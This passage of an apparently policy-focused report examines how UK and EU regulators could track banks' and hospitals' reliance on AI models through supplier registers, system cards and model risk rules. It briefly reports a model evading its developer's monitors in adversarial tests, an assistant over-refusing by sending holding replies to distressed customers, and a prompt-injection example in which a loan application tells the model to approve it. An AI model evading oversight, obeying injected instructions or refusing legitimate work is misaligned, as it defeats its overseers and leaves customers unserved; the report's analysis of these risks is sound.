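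Some of the 41 probably have a written plan. Testing it would mean moving the work to another provider, or doing without the provider for a while, and seeing what fails. The bank could switch off the complaints assistant for a week and see whether its staff can keep up with the letters.

Three providers account for 79% of the reported relationships. If the 41 are spread similarly, about 32 involve those three companies. A plan that works when one bank leaves a provider may fail when twenty leave in the same week, because they would compete for the same spare capacity. A regulator with all the plans could discover this problem, which no bank can find by testing only its own.

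These figures are for cloud and computing, and replacing a model is somewhat different. The vendor can often send its requests to another developer's model with little new code, but it then has to rewrite its prompts and retest everything. In February 2026 the Bank of England summarised roundtables at which some participants expected switching to get harder as firms build models into agents that run core processes. Wraight reports that 40% of the survey's respondents consider critical third-party dependencies a high or severe concern today, and that 63% expect them to be one within three years.

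### Registers of suppliers

A compulsory register avoids the survey's problem with volunteers. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial firms to keep a register of all their contracts for IT services, which national regulators collect every year. For each contract, the firm names the supplier and records which of the firm's functions the service supports, how hard the supplier would be to replace and whether an exit plan exists. If the function is critical or important, the firm must also list the subcontractors that the service depends on. An insurer that uses a vendor's product to assess claims might therefore have to name the company that developed the model.

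A firm would not have to name the AI model it uses in DORA's register. The register's fixed list of service types includes data analysis and software as a service, but not AI models. A regulator could learn that forty insurers depend on one developer and still not know whether they use the same model, or whether some of them only rent storage from that developer.

Firms also struggle to fill in the register correctly. In a 2024 trial run, about 1,000 firms submitted registers to the European supervisory authorities, and only 6.5% passed every data quality check. Half of the others failed fewer than five of the 116 checks. But even a small mistake, such as a misspelt company name or a wrong identification number, can hide that two firms share a supplier.

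The UK will have a narrower register from 18 March 2027. Banks, building societies, larger insurers and many payment firms will have to submit an annual list of their "material" third-party arrangements, under rules in the FCA's *Operational Incident and Third Party Reporting* (2026) and the PRA's *PS7/26* (2026). They will also have to notify regulators before entering into such an arrangement or significantly changing one. Banks already keep registers of their outsourcing, but the new rules standardise the information and put it in one place. The regulators will use it to look for suppliers whose failure would affect many firms, and to advise the Treasury on which to designate for direct oversight.

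The PRA's *Notification of Third-Party Arrangements and Operational Incident Reporting Instrument 2026* (2026) defines an arrangement as material according to how important "a disruption or failure in the performance" of the service would be. That definition works well for a payments processor, which either processes payments or doesn't, but less well for the complaints assistant. If the assistant stopped, staff would write the letters and customers would wait longer, so the bank could reasonably leave it off the register. The more serious danger is that the assistant keeps running and sends the wrong letter to people in debt.

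### Inventories and incident reports

Firms' inventories should contain more information about models than a register of suppliers does. The PRA expects larger banks to keep an inventory of their models as part of model risk management, including details such as each model's purpose and limitations. The PRA doesn't routinely see these inventories but can ask for them.

A firm can list a model in its inventory only if somebody recognises that the model is there. A bank's complaints department may have bought its drafting assistant as ordinary software, so it might appear only on the IT department's list of applications. Or the vendor may have sold the bank a plain filing system in 2021 and added the drafting feature in an update. The bank would then have acquired a general-purpose model without the checks that a purchase triggers. A bank can find staff using public chatbots by comparing its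 inventory with its network traffic, but this won't reveal a model that runs behind the vendor's own servers.

Incident reports can expose a dependency that nobody listed. More than 40% of the incidents reported in 2025 had links to third-party providers, according to Financial Reporter's *FCA confirms new incident reporting and third party rules*. From March 2027, the FCA, the PRA and the Bank of England will share one reporting portal and one definition of an incident. An incident is an event, or a series of linked events, that disrupts a service to someone outside the firm or compromises that person's data. Firms must report it if they reasonably believe it poses a risk of "intolerable levels of harm" to consumers, or a risk to the market or the soundness of a firm.

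The rules exclude near misses. Firms asked for this because they worried about having to report trivial events, and the regulators wanted to capture only serious ones. The FCA has also cut the form to ten required questions for about 90% of firms. These choices are sensible for outages, but for AI they mean regulators miss many of the small, odd results that could reveal a shared defect.

The bank's extra holding replies would probably go unreported. Someone at the bank would have to connect the replies, realise that they went to customers who had mentioned suicide, and judge the harm serious enough to report. If five banks use the same model, each might see a dozen such replies. The FCA's guidance treats events with the same root cause as linked, but each bank can link only the events it sees.

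### Health care and central government

Health care has some large surveys, but they seem to offer less evidence on which general-purpose models are in use. *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analysed responses from 2,425 American hospitals to a 2023 survey. It found that 65% of the hospitals used predictive models, for example to spot patients likely to deteriorate. Of those hospitals, 79% got models from the company that supplied their electronic records, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had checked for bias. The sample is much bigger than the Bank of England's, and the dependence on suppliers looks at least as strong. But the survey mostly predates hospitals' use of large language models, and it identifies who sold the model to the hospital, not what the seller built it on.

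In Britain, some use of these models happens outside procurement. Blease and colleagues (2024), in *Generative artificial intelligence in primary care*, surveyed 1,006 general practitioners and found that 20% had used generative AI tools in clinical practice, most often ChatGPT. A register of suppliers would miss a doctor's use of a public chatbot. A list of approved medical devices would miss it too, because the chatbot's developer doesn't sell it as a device. The US Food and Drug Administration publishes a list of AI-enabled devices and said in 2025 that it would explore ways to tag those that contain general-purpose models, which suggests that regulators began asking about these models only recently.

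The UK's central government has a register that collects nearly the information a sectoral regulator would need. Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, departments must publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about the public or deals with the public directly. The template has fields for the supplier and the model's name and version. But the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that departments had published only 33 records by that January. The standard was already mandatory for them, but no outside regulator was enforcing it.

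### What a useful register would record

A financial regulator could add a few fields about models to the registers that firms must already keep. The entry for the complaints assistant might look like this.

| Field | Example entry | Who knows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | The developer's exact name for it | Vendor |
| Version | Version number and start date, or "updates automatically" | Vendor and host |
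| Vendor chain | Vendor, cloud host and developer, in order | Vendor |
| Use | Drafts replies to complaints; staff approve each letter | Bank |
| Materiality | Medium overall, high for customers in debt | Bank |
| Fallback | Staff write the letters; last tested in May | Bank |

The bank needs the vendor's help with half of these fields, so it should secure that help in the contract. Vendors may resist, because their choice of model can be a trade secret and naming it makes it easier for a bank to go directly to the developer. Confidential reporting to the regulator would address much of this concern. Participants in the Bank of England's roundtables suggested that the Bank of England could bring financial and technology companies together to agree minimum standards for AI suppliers. A good first standard would be telling customers which model they are using.

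Firms should be able to write "unknown" when they don't know which model a product uses, or they will guess. If thirty banks write "unknown" beside the same vendor's name, the regulator knows which company to ask. The regulator would also have to publish standard names for models. Otherwise one bank will name the model, another will name the cloud service that hosts it, and a search will treat them as different products.

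Firms will object to the cost, with some justification. Respondents to the PRA's consultation said that DORA had cost far more to implement than the PRA expected its own rules to cost, and the PRA removed some data fields from its templates in response. Filling in six fields for every spam filter would waste time, so a regulator could require them only for high-materiality systems and for systems that affect how a firm treats individual customers. The second condition matters because firms rate materiality themselves and may underrate their systems to avoid paperwork.

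An annual return is also too slow for the version field, because a model can change several times between returns. The bank could keep that field up to date in its own records and send it when asked. If one bank then traced an increase in its holding replies to a model change, the FCA could search the register for other banks using the same model, ask them which version they were running on the day of the change, and have them reread the letters they sent that week.

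## Reading and checking what developers disclose

Once a regulator has found that thirty banks use the same model, it can start by reading what the developer has published about it, which requires no legal powers. Developers usually publish a lot, but they seldom write for bank supervisors, so much of the work is finding the parts that apply.

### What developers publish and hand over

The longest document is usually the system card, a report on a model's abilities, tests, risks and safeguards that the developer publishes when it releases the model. Several shorter documents accompany it.

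A usage policy sets out what customers may not do with the model. OpenAI's policy of October 2025, for example, banned customers from automating high-stakes decisions about credit, insurance or medical care without human review. A lender needs to know about such a ban because breaking it could mean losing access to the model. But the ban doesn't show how often the model would get a lending decision wrong.

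Auditors who issue security certificates don't have to check whether a model's answers are correct, though the certificates can look like the strongest evidence available because they come from outside the company. A SOC 2 report covers a company's controls over customer data, ISO 27001 covers how it manages information security, and the newer ISO 42001 covers how it manages its AI work. A developer could hold all three while its model gives users made-up deadlines for going to the ombudsman.

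Contract terms set how long the developer keeps the text it receives, whether it may train on that text and who pays when something goes wrong. Under standard terms, the developer often supplies the model "as is" and caps its liability. In the complaints case, those terms bind the vendor, so the bank has to read its own contract with the vendor to find out what protection it has.

### What EU law adds

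The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare two packages of information. One goes to the AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees these models, and to national authorities, but only when they ask. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 53 AI Act Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, it covers how the developer trained and tested the model and the results of its evaluation. The other goes to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems, such as the complaints vendor. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists its minimum contents:

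- the tasks the developer intends the model for, and the kinds of system it can go into
- the usage policy, the licence, the release date and the methods of distribution
- how the model works with outside hardware and software, and which software versions matter
- the architecture and the number of parameters (roughly, how many weights the model has)
- the type, format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
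- the technical means of building the model into a product, such as instructions and tools
- where applicable, the type and origin of the data used for training, testing and validation, and how the developer curated it

The list doesn't include test results. The vendor would learn the longest letter the model can read, but not how often the model misstates a deadline or how its safeguards respond to a letter that mentions suicide. Similarly, a hospital with a tool for summarising notes wouldn't learn how often the model omits a drug allergy, or whether the developer's test notes resembled the hospital's own.

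Annex XII sets a minimum. The documentation must also give vendors a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations (Steptoe, 2024). A developer that knows its model misreads dates should therefore probably tell vendors, though the Act doesn't define how much detail is enough. The Act also protects trade secrets, so developers can withhold some information. It exempts models released under a free and open-source licence from the duty, except for the most powerful ones.

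The developer owes the package to whoever integrates the model. A bank that built its own assistant on the model would be entitled to the package, but one that bought the assistant has to ask its vendor for a copy.

The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with these duties, combines the two packages in one *Model Documentation Form*, where crosses show whether each item is for the AI Office, national authorities or vendors. Developers should give vendors the items marked for them without waiting for a request. A national authority has to go through the AI Office, which must give the developer a legal basis and a purpose for the request. The Code allows such requests only when "strictly necessary", as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu. The FCA can't use this route because it is not a national authority under the Act. Its best chance is to get a copy from a vendor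 that sells in both the EU and the UK and is free to share it.

A completed form doesn't prove good conduct. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* quotes a caveat that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. Enforcement is also recent. *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) gives a timetable under which the AI Office could enforce the rules for new models from August 2026, and for older ones only from August 2027.

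### Reading a system card as a supervisor

A developer's change log is a good place for a supervisor to start. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on 3 September, and its log had six entries by the end of the month. On 22 September OpenAI revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, because it had misconfigured the original runs. A hospital comparing products in the nineteen days before the revision would have used the wrong figures. OpenAI deserves credit for the correction, but the log entry doesn't give the size of the change, so a hospital that hadn't saved the first version couldn't tell from the entry whether it mattered.

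Anthropic also corrected one of Claude Opus 4.6's scores on BrowseComp, a web research test, lowering it from 83.97% to 83.73% after finding three more answers that the model had reached by unintended routes. The difference is too small to affect a purchase, but a deployer that relies on a published score should note the date it read the score.

For the bank with the complaints assistant, the most relevant part of the Astra card is a test using difficult conversations about self-harm and violence. OpenAI checked whether the model notices implicit signs of danger and responds safely, and reports significant gains. Its main measure here is whether a response breaks OpenAI's safety policies. A response that gave a helpline number instead of drafting the letter would probably pass, but that is the failure the bank needs to avoid. OpenAI also found that the model refused harmless requests less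 often, which is closer to what the bank needs. Neither result shows how the model would respond to an angry letter about overdraft charges that mentions suicide in its fourth paragraph.

The bank couldn't repeat these tests from OpenAI's description, which leaves out the conversations and the grader's instructions. OpenAI has a decent reason to withhold some of the conversations, since many of its safety tests came from real users. It also warns that its error rates don't represent ordinary traffic, because it chose hard cases, and that it ran the policy tests without the finished product's extra safeguards. The bank's assistant has those safeguards, plus the vendor's prompt and filters.

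Prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions to the model in a document, matters to both banks and lenders. For example, a loan application could include a line telling the model to approve it. On one set of automated attacks, Astra's resistance rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which means about 2 attacks in 1,000 succeeded, compared with about 38 before. That is a large improvement if the attacks resemble those a fraudster would try. In *GPT 5.5*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz questioned an earlier OpenAI test on which one model scored 99.8%. He thought the score was far too high for a realistic test and complained that OpenAI didn't describe exactly what it was measuring. OpenAI has since retired two of its older injection tests because recent models had nearly reached the maximum score. This is reasonable, but it makes it harder for a regulator to track one measure across system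 cards.

A lender would also want to know what data the model was trained on and whether it treats similar applicants alike. The card's section on training data won't help with either. OpenAI says there that it used "diverse datasets" and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information, but it doesn't name any sources.

Some of the most useful disclosures are unflattering. OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that in adversarial tests the model could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors. A developer has little reason to invent a finding like that, so a supervisor can trust it more readily than a favorable one. Given this finding, a bank that plans to supervise an AI agent by reading its reasoning should have a second method of catching mistakes.

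The settings a developer uses for a test also matter. For its August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran the safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, because most people use those, and the capability tests at the highest, to find the model's upper limit. Both choices are reasonable, but a bank that picks one setting for its assistant can't assume that both sets of results apply to it. In the card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI (2026) also treated that model's safety results as good proxies for those of GPT-5.5 Pro, which runs the same underlying model with more computation.

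Much of a system card is typically about catastrophic risks. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 begins with biological weapons, the automation of AI research and cyber attacks. These are sensible priorities for a developer, but they have little to do with the work of a complaints department. A bank might still find useful information in the card. Anthropic warns that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters will block some harmless requests, which the bank's IT security team should know before it builds anything on the model.

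### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Readers can't tell from one card whether its developer is unusually open or secretive. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of a yearly exercise, provides the best comparison. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering what goes into a model (such as data and computing power), the model itself, and what happens after release. The team invited 23 companies to submit reports. Seven did, and the team compiled reports on six others from public information. Two people scored each indicator separately, agreeing 89% of the time, and companies could then contest their scores.

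Companies averaged 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies scored lowest on the properties of training data, such as its size and languages, earning 15% of the available points on average. Usage data was next lowest at 25%, followed by computing power at 26%.

The results on testing matter more to a bank or a hospital than the overall scores do.

| What the company discloses | Companies, out of 13 |
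| --- | --- |
| A log of changes to the model | 13 |
| Results of tests of the model's abilities | 12 |
| Results of pre-release risk tests, published at release | 4 |
| Evidence of how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating its ability tests | 2 |
| Code and prompts for repeating its risk tests | 1 |
| How far the training data overlaps with the test questions | 0 |

The last row is a serious gap. A model trained on the test questions can score well on them and still do badly on new ones, and an outsider without the training data has trouble telling whether this has happened.

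The average had been 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. Much of the drop since 2024 may come from changes in how the index was compiled. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team made several indicators stricter, and that 30% of the companies it approached agreed to submit reports, down from 74%. Wan and colleagues count 55 indicators as completely new and 9 as unchanged. Some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, which scored well overall, disclosed the computing power and energy behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

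A regulator shouldn't use the total score as a safety rating or as a guide to which model a bank should buy. Companies earn points for disclosing water use and organisation charts, which have no bearing on complaint letters. They also earn points for effort, and the average company gained nearly ten points while contesting its first score. The team scored the models that were current in May 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which have long since had successors. The individual indicators are more useful. For example, six of the companies published no protocol for numbering and retiring versions, which should worry any bank that needs to know which version it is running.

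### Why disclosure is selective

Much of the pattern follows from how each disclosure helps or harms the developer. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and that companies keep details of their computing secret from competitors because they have invested heavily in it. Good test scores help to sell a model, whereas disclosing a risk could later support a customer's lawsuit. All 13 companies publish their terms of use, which can help them in court.

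Security is a fair reason for some secrecy. If a developer published exactly how its filters spot fraud, fraudsters could use the details to evade them. But companies can overuse this argument. Eight of the 13 described how they protect their models' weights from theft, and Wan and colleagues judged that this much detail weakens security little, if at all.

These pressures don't explain why companies differ so much. IBM earned all 34 points for what goes into its model, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none, so choice evidently plays a large part. The comparison is a little unfair, because IBM put the cost of building one of its small Granite models at about $10 million, and a company spending far more on a leading model probably has more to hide from its rivals. The type of customer may also matter. According to Stanford CRFM, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses earned on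 average about five times as many of these points as the rest. Yet one company declined to take part because, it said, this kind of transparency doesn't suit firms that sell to businesses.

Even with full disclosure, the bank would lack some of the information it needs, because no developer can test its model on every customer's work. For HealthBench Professional, a harder medical test, Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with doctors who had unlimited time and access to the web. The best system, GPT-5.4 inside OpenAI's product for clinicians, scored higher than both the doctors and GPT-5.4 on its own. The software around a model can noticeably change its results, so a hospital shouldn't assume that another vendor's product will do as well just because it runs on GPT-5.4.

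### How much weight to give a claim

Suppose the vendor tells the bank that its assistant gets ombudsman deadlines right. The bank, or a supervisor reading the bank's file, could grade the claim by the evidence for it.

| Grade | What the vendor offers | What the bank can do with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bare assertion | "Our letters are accurate" | Ask for evidence |
| Described method | Staff checked 500 drafts from a named version and found no wrong deadline | Judge whether the test fits its own letters |
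| Repeatable test | The 500 complaints, the prompt, the settings and the marking rules | Run the test again |
| Outside evaluation | Results from an independent tester that chose its own complaints | Rely less on the vendor's honesty |
| Enforceable right to check | A contract that lets the bank test each new version and leave if errors pass a limit | Check for itself and act on the result |

If there are no errors in the 500-draft test, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.6%. If the bank sends 4,000 letters a month, that rate would mean 24 wrong deadlines each month.

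The grades measure how well someone can verify a claim, not whether the claim matters to the deployer. An outside evaluation of the wrong task may be less useful to the bank than a plain description of the right task. For example, Anthropic reports that the research group METR tested Mythos 5.1 and that METR's findings on how far the model could speed up AI research were consistent with Anthropic's own. This is good evidence about AI research, but it has no bearing on deadlines. Tests by government institutes can have the same limitation.

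Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) claims that Fable 5.2 "sets a new bar in coding, finance, and the sciences". For finance, this is a bare assertion that names no task, score or rival, so a bank shouldn't file it as evidence. A supervisor could ask whether the model's system card supports it. Anthropic's card for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 has a section that describes two finance tests and discusses their limitations. Comparable detail for Fable 5.2 would raise the claim to a described method. The bank would then have to check what the tests involved. One of the two used for Opus 4.6, Finance Agent, concerns research into companies' public filings, which is very different from deciding whether a customer in debt should get a refund.

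OpenAI's claim that its models outperform doctors on HealthBench earns a higher grade because the test is repeatable. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that 262 doctors from 60 countries helped write 5,000 realistic medical scenarios, with about 48,000 marking points in total. OpenAI published the scenarios and the marking code, so a hospital with access to a model can run the test itself. The test's main weakness is that another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, marks the answers, although OpenAI compared its marks with doctors' ratings. The scenarios are conversations, so a good score is only indirect evidence about a tool that summarises notes.

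A related claim ranks lower because a hospital can't use it without knowing the starting rate. OpenAI said that the rate of incorrect health statements had fallen by 71% in two months, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new health upgrade beats doctor-written answers, OpenAI says*. That could mean a fall from 10% to 2.9%, which would leave a tool that few doctors should trust unchecked, or from 0.1% to 0.03%, which would be impressive.

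Neither claim comes with an enforceable right to check it. A deployer normally has to get that right from its contract, which lets it discover a false claim sooner than if it relied on a regulator. Regulators can sometimes act after the event, as the Texas attorney general did in 2024 over a company's accuracy claims for its hospital software.

### Should the law fix a standard form?

Supporters of compulsory disclosure can point out that voluntary disclosure has worked poorly. Fewer companies now cooperate with the index, and Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to improve transparency in several of the weakest areas. Supporters also have evidence that companies disclose more when asked specific questions. In 2024, when the index team first asked companies to report against a fixed list, each company made new information public on about 17 of the 100 indicators on average. A common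 form would also save work, since thirty banks could read one set of answers and compare it with another developer's. Free Systems' *Model Cards* project has turned system cards into trading cards so that people can compare models and spot gaps in the reporting, a step that would be unnecessary if the originals were easy to compare.

The main argument against mandatory disclosure is that companies can comply without revealing anything useful. Under the index's old criteria, a company could earn a point for describing a model's capabilities as vaguely as "text generation". The team called such disclosures not useful and rewrote the criteria, but a legislature would take longer to make such a change. Companies that signed the EU's Code scored slightly higher than those that didn't, but most of the difference came from disclosures about what happens after release, such as usage policies, rather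 than from better information about the models. Paperwork can also give false reassurance. Most firms in the October survey of British finance already relied on vendors' assurances, and only a minority claimed deep knowledge of the systems they had bought.

At the Bank of England's roundtables in late 2025, most firms saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI, but some suggested agreed minimum standards for AI suppliers. They complained that negotiations dragged because suppliers varied in how well they understood the rules that banks and insurers have to follow. Others thought such standards would eventually emerge from the market, with some drawbacks in the meantime. Several argued that tracing how a model turns inputs into outputs is no longer workable for complex AI, and that firms should put more effort into testing and monitoring. If they are right, a form listing a model's architecture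 and parameter count would be of little use to firms.

The idea has come up repeatedly since. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2025) list "third-party assurance and minimum standards" among the main concerns of a workshop on firms' dependence on a few suppliers. By the following June, according to the 2026 minutes, members thought an industry group's existing work on resilience could be a foundation for more consistency. That group's AI taskforce had published baseline guidance in May 2025, which the Bank describes as covering third-party and legal matters, among others. But the guidance is for financial firms, and developers can ignore it.

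A short compulsory form seems worth having if it covers only facts that the developer alone knows and nearly every deployer needs. It could cover which version and settings the developer tested, the model's known failures, what its safeguards do when triggered, how long the developer keeps data and how it will announce changes. A developer could answer all of this without revealing its training data or showing rivals how to copy the model. Questions about how well the model writes complaint letters don't belong on the form, because the developer doesn't know the answer.

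The UK could get much of this without legislation if banks that share a model asked its developer for the same page of answers. They would probably want a regulator present, since competitors that jointly refuse to buy from a supplier risk breaking competition law.

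## Holding banks and insurers responsible for models they bought

British financial regulators hold the bank responsible for what its complaints assistant does, regardless of what the vendor and the developer disclose. This is their main way of dealing with models they can't inspect. They regulate the deployer and leave it to get the information it needs from its suppliers or manage without it.

The most detailed expectations are in the PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), usually called SS1/23. They took effect in May 2024 and cover models that a bank buys as well as those it builds. They apply only to UK banks, building societies and large investment firms that have the PRA's permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. They do not apply to insurers, credit unions or smaller banks without that permission, though the PRA suggests that those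 banks may find the principles useful.

If the bank with the complaints assistant is large enough to fall under SS1/23, its staff must apply five principles to the assistant. The PRA wrote these principles mainly with credit and market risk models in mind. An insurer buying the same product would face broader rules on outsourcing, senior managers and customers, which give much less detail on how to check a model.

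### Classifying the assistant

Under principle 1, a bank should decide what counts as a model, list its models and rate the risk of each. The PRA defines a model as a method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into output. The output can be qualitative, so a drafted letter can count as output. The assistant also suggests whether the bank owes the customer money, which is a basis for a business decision.

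The rating combines materiality and complexity. Materiality depends partly on how many customers the model affects and how much it could affect the bank's solvency and financial performance. A few thousand letters a month won't threaten a large bank's solvency, so the assistant could easily get a low rating. This is a weakness of using SS1/23 for such products, because the PRA's job is to keep banks solvent and its scale gives little weight to a customer in debt who receives the wrong reply.

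The PRA expects a bank to rate a complex model as higher risk, for example when it uses unstructured data, when staff can't explain it in plain terms or when its results are hard to reproduce. All of these apply to the assistant. The bank can assess complexity without access to the model, because whatever it can't find out counts towards a higher rating. It might rate the assistant medium risk overall and high risk for complaints from customers in debt. The rating determines how thoroughly and how often the bank checks the assistant.

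### Questions for the vendor

Principle 2 concerns governance. The board sets limits on the errors it will tolerate, and remains responsible for model risk when the bank buys from outside. The PRA also lists what a bank should do about a vendor's model:

- satisfy itself that the model has been through validation to the bank's own standards
- verify that the vendor's data and assumptions are relevant
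- validate its own use of the product, and keep monitoring it against the bank's own results

The bank can validate and monitor its own use of the model with little help. Checking earlier validation is harder, because the vendor can show tests of its complaints product but only licenses the underlying model from its developer. Verifying the training data is close to impossible, because the developer hasn't described it to the vendor, whereas a company that sells credit scores can describe the borrowers whose records it used.

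Principle 3, on development and use, has the same problem. The PRA expects the data behind a model to represent the bank's customers and to be free of inappropriate bias. It also expects documentation that would let an outside expert understand the model and replicate its results, but for vendors' models the documents need only be detailed enough for the bank to validate its own use. If the data don't represent its customers, the PRA expects the bank to assess the possible effects, rate the model as riskier and warn the people who use it. It seems sensible for the bank to do the same when it doesn't know what data the model was built on.

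The bank's questions should therefore be mostly about the product:

- Which model and version does it run on, and how much notice will the bank get of a change?
- What is in the system prompt?
- What does the product do when the model declines to draft a letter?
- Which tests did the vendor run, on whose complaints, and can the bank repeat them?

Asking about declined drafts would have revealed the holding reply before any customer received one. A bank that sends every supplier the same security questionnaire is unlikely to think of asking. According to MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026), the FCA reported in April 2026 on its work with about 140 firms the previous year. It called it a "challenge" for them to assess whether suppliers' use of AI fitted their own risk frameworks. This is consistent with the October survey, in which most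 firms claimed little knowledge of the systems they bought.

### Validation on the bank's own complaints

Principle 4 requires a review by people who didn't develop the model and have no stake in its approval. A bank that buys a model can easily meet that condition. It is harder to meet the PRA's expectation that the review cover every component, including the calculations, and judge whether the theory behind the model is sound. With a lending model, a validator can ask why a recent change of address lowers an applicant's score. But when a general-purpose model answers a complaint about overdraft charges, no comparable theory explains why it wrote a particular sentence.

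The validators have to rely on results instead. Unlike the vendor and the developer, the bank holds years of real complaints, the letters its staff sent and the ombudsman's decisions on the cases that went further. The validators can run old complaints through the assistant, mix its drafts with the staff's letters and ask experienced complaint handlers to mark them without knowing which is which. The PRA encourages this sort of comparison with an alternative where practicable.

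It matters a great deal which complaints the validators test. Suppose the bank gets 4,000 complaints a month and one in 400 mentions suicide. A random sample of 500 would probably contain one or two of these, while two years of files would contain about 240, and the validators could test all of them.

Even this would miss the fault if the developer tightened its safeguard a month after approval. The PRA expects monitoring and periodic revalidation for that reason. The Mills Review puts more weight on this for general-purpose models, and Freshfields (2026) describe it as calling for a shift from validation at deployment towards live monitoring. In SS1/23, the PRA also wants banks to analyse overrides, meaning cases where staff adjust a model's output. This check adapts well to letters. If the bank's staff normally rewrite a fifth of the drafts and suddenly rewrite a third, something has probably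 changed. If they rewrite none, they may no longer be reading the drafts.

### Limits, human review and a fallback

Principle 5 covers what a bank does about a model's weaknesses. The usual remedy for a numerical model is to adjust the result, for example by adding a margin if the model underestimates mortgage losses. This doesn't work when the output is text, such as a letter. But the PRA also lets banks restrict a model, either by allowing its use only under strict controls or by prohibiting it for certain purposes. A bank can do either without knowing anything about the weights, so this principle suits bought models better than the others do.

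The bank could adopt the kind of limit that the FCA could order, and send any letter that mentions debt, bereavement or self-harm to an employee before it reaches the model. The bank's own keyword filter would catch most of these letters. It would miss some ("I can't go on like this" contains no obvious keyword), so the bank would also count holding replies every day and investigate any rise.

An approval can easily require human review, but doing the review well is hard. An employee who reads the assistant's draft first sees a polite holding reply with no mistakes and approves it. To notice the problem, the employee has to read the complaint first. Reviewing 4,000 complaints a month at five minutes each takes 333 hours, or a little over two full-time staff. If the bank's business case assumed thirty seconds each, or 33 hours in total, hardly anyone will be reading the complaints.

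The fallback also depends on staffing. If the assistant fails, employees have to write the letters, so a bank that cut its complaints team after buying the software has no fallback, even if its plan describes one.

### The manager who signs

Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, people in the top jobs at banks, insurers and many other financial firms need regulators' approval, and each has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can take action against that manager personally, but it must prove that the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

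The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the regime has no prescribed responsibility for AI, so each firm has to decide who is responsible for it. SS1/23 makes a senior manager, often the chief risk officer, responsible for the bank's overall approach to models, while the owners and users of a particular model stay responsible for that model. WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026) advises firms to assign responsibility for approving uses of AI, managing model and data risk, overseeing outside AI services and keeping operations resilient. In a large bank, four different people could have these responsibilities, and the holding replies would concern all of them.

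The senior manager who oversees complaints is probably the best person to sign for the complaints assistant, because that manager can recognise a bad letter and has the authority to switch the assistant off. A technology chief who signs because the money came from the IT budget may be unable to spot a bad letter and reluctant to switch the assistant off.

*Deploying AI in financial services in the UK*, by the law firm Kennedys, recommends that financial firms be able to show who owns a process that uses AI, who approved it, what controls apply and how they monitor it. The approval for the complaints assistant might look like this.

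| Part of the approval | What the bank records |
| --- | --- |
| Rating | Medium; high for customers in debt |
| Evidence | Blind marking of 740 old complaints, 240 of them mentioning suicide |
| Not known | Training data; the developer's unpublished tests; what triggers its safeguards |
| Limits | No complaints about debt, bereavement or self-harm |
| Human review | An employee reads each complaint before the draft |
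| Stop rule | Suspend the assistant if holding replies double in a week |
| Fallback | Staff write the letters; enough trained staff to do so for a month |
| Sign-off | Senior manager for complaints, for twelve months or until the model changes |

The "not known" row lets the manager see why the limits are there. A supervisor can also compare it with the limits, since many unknowns but few limits suggest that the bank approved the product too easily. This is the row a bank will be most tempted to leave out, because it is awkward to sign a page that lists what you don't know.

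### Foreseeable harm under the Consumer Duty

The Consumer Duty covers much of what SS1/23 misses, because it applies to insurers and small lenders as well as big banks and concerns what happens to customers. It requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers. *FCA Board Focuses on AI*, by Davis, Maclean and colleagues, reports that the FCA's board asked how anyone could "foresee harm" where AI is involved.

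The holding replies suggest a partial answer. The bank couldn't have predicted that the developer would tighten a particular safeguard in a particular month. But it knew that some of its customers write about suicide, and it could easily have learned that developers train models to be cautious about the subject. It could therefore have foreseen a bad reply to those customers, though not the cause. It would be much harder to call a fault foreseeable if it appeared only when a customer used a rare phrase that no tester would think to try.

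The Mills Review proposed no change to this allocation of responsibility. According to Grant Thornton's *Embedding Consumer Duty in an AI governance framework*, the review emphasised that firms remain responsible for customers' outcomes even when an AI system acts autonomously. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* predicts that the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers regime will stay as they are, with some clarification of how they apply to autonomous AI.

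The Duty doesn't tell a firm how to test anything. *What FCA wants to see from advisers using AI*, by the law firm Foot Anstey, tells financial advisers to work closely with suppliers to understand how products work and what they do with data, and to evaluate the products' performance and fairness. A two-person advice firm can ask its supplier about all of this but may struggle to judge the answers.

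### What supervisors heard from firms, and what they said

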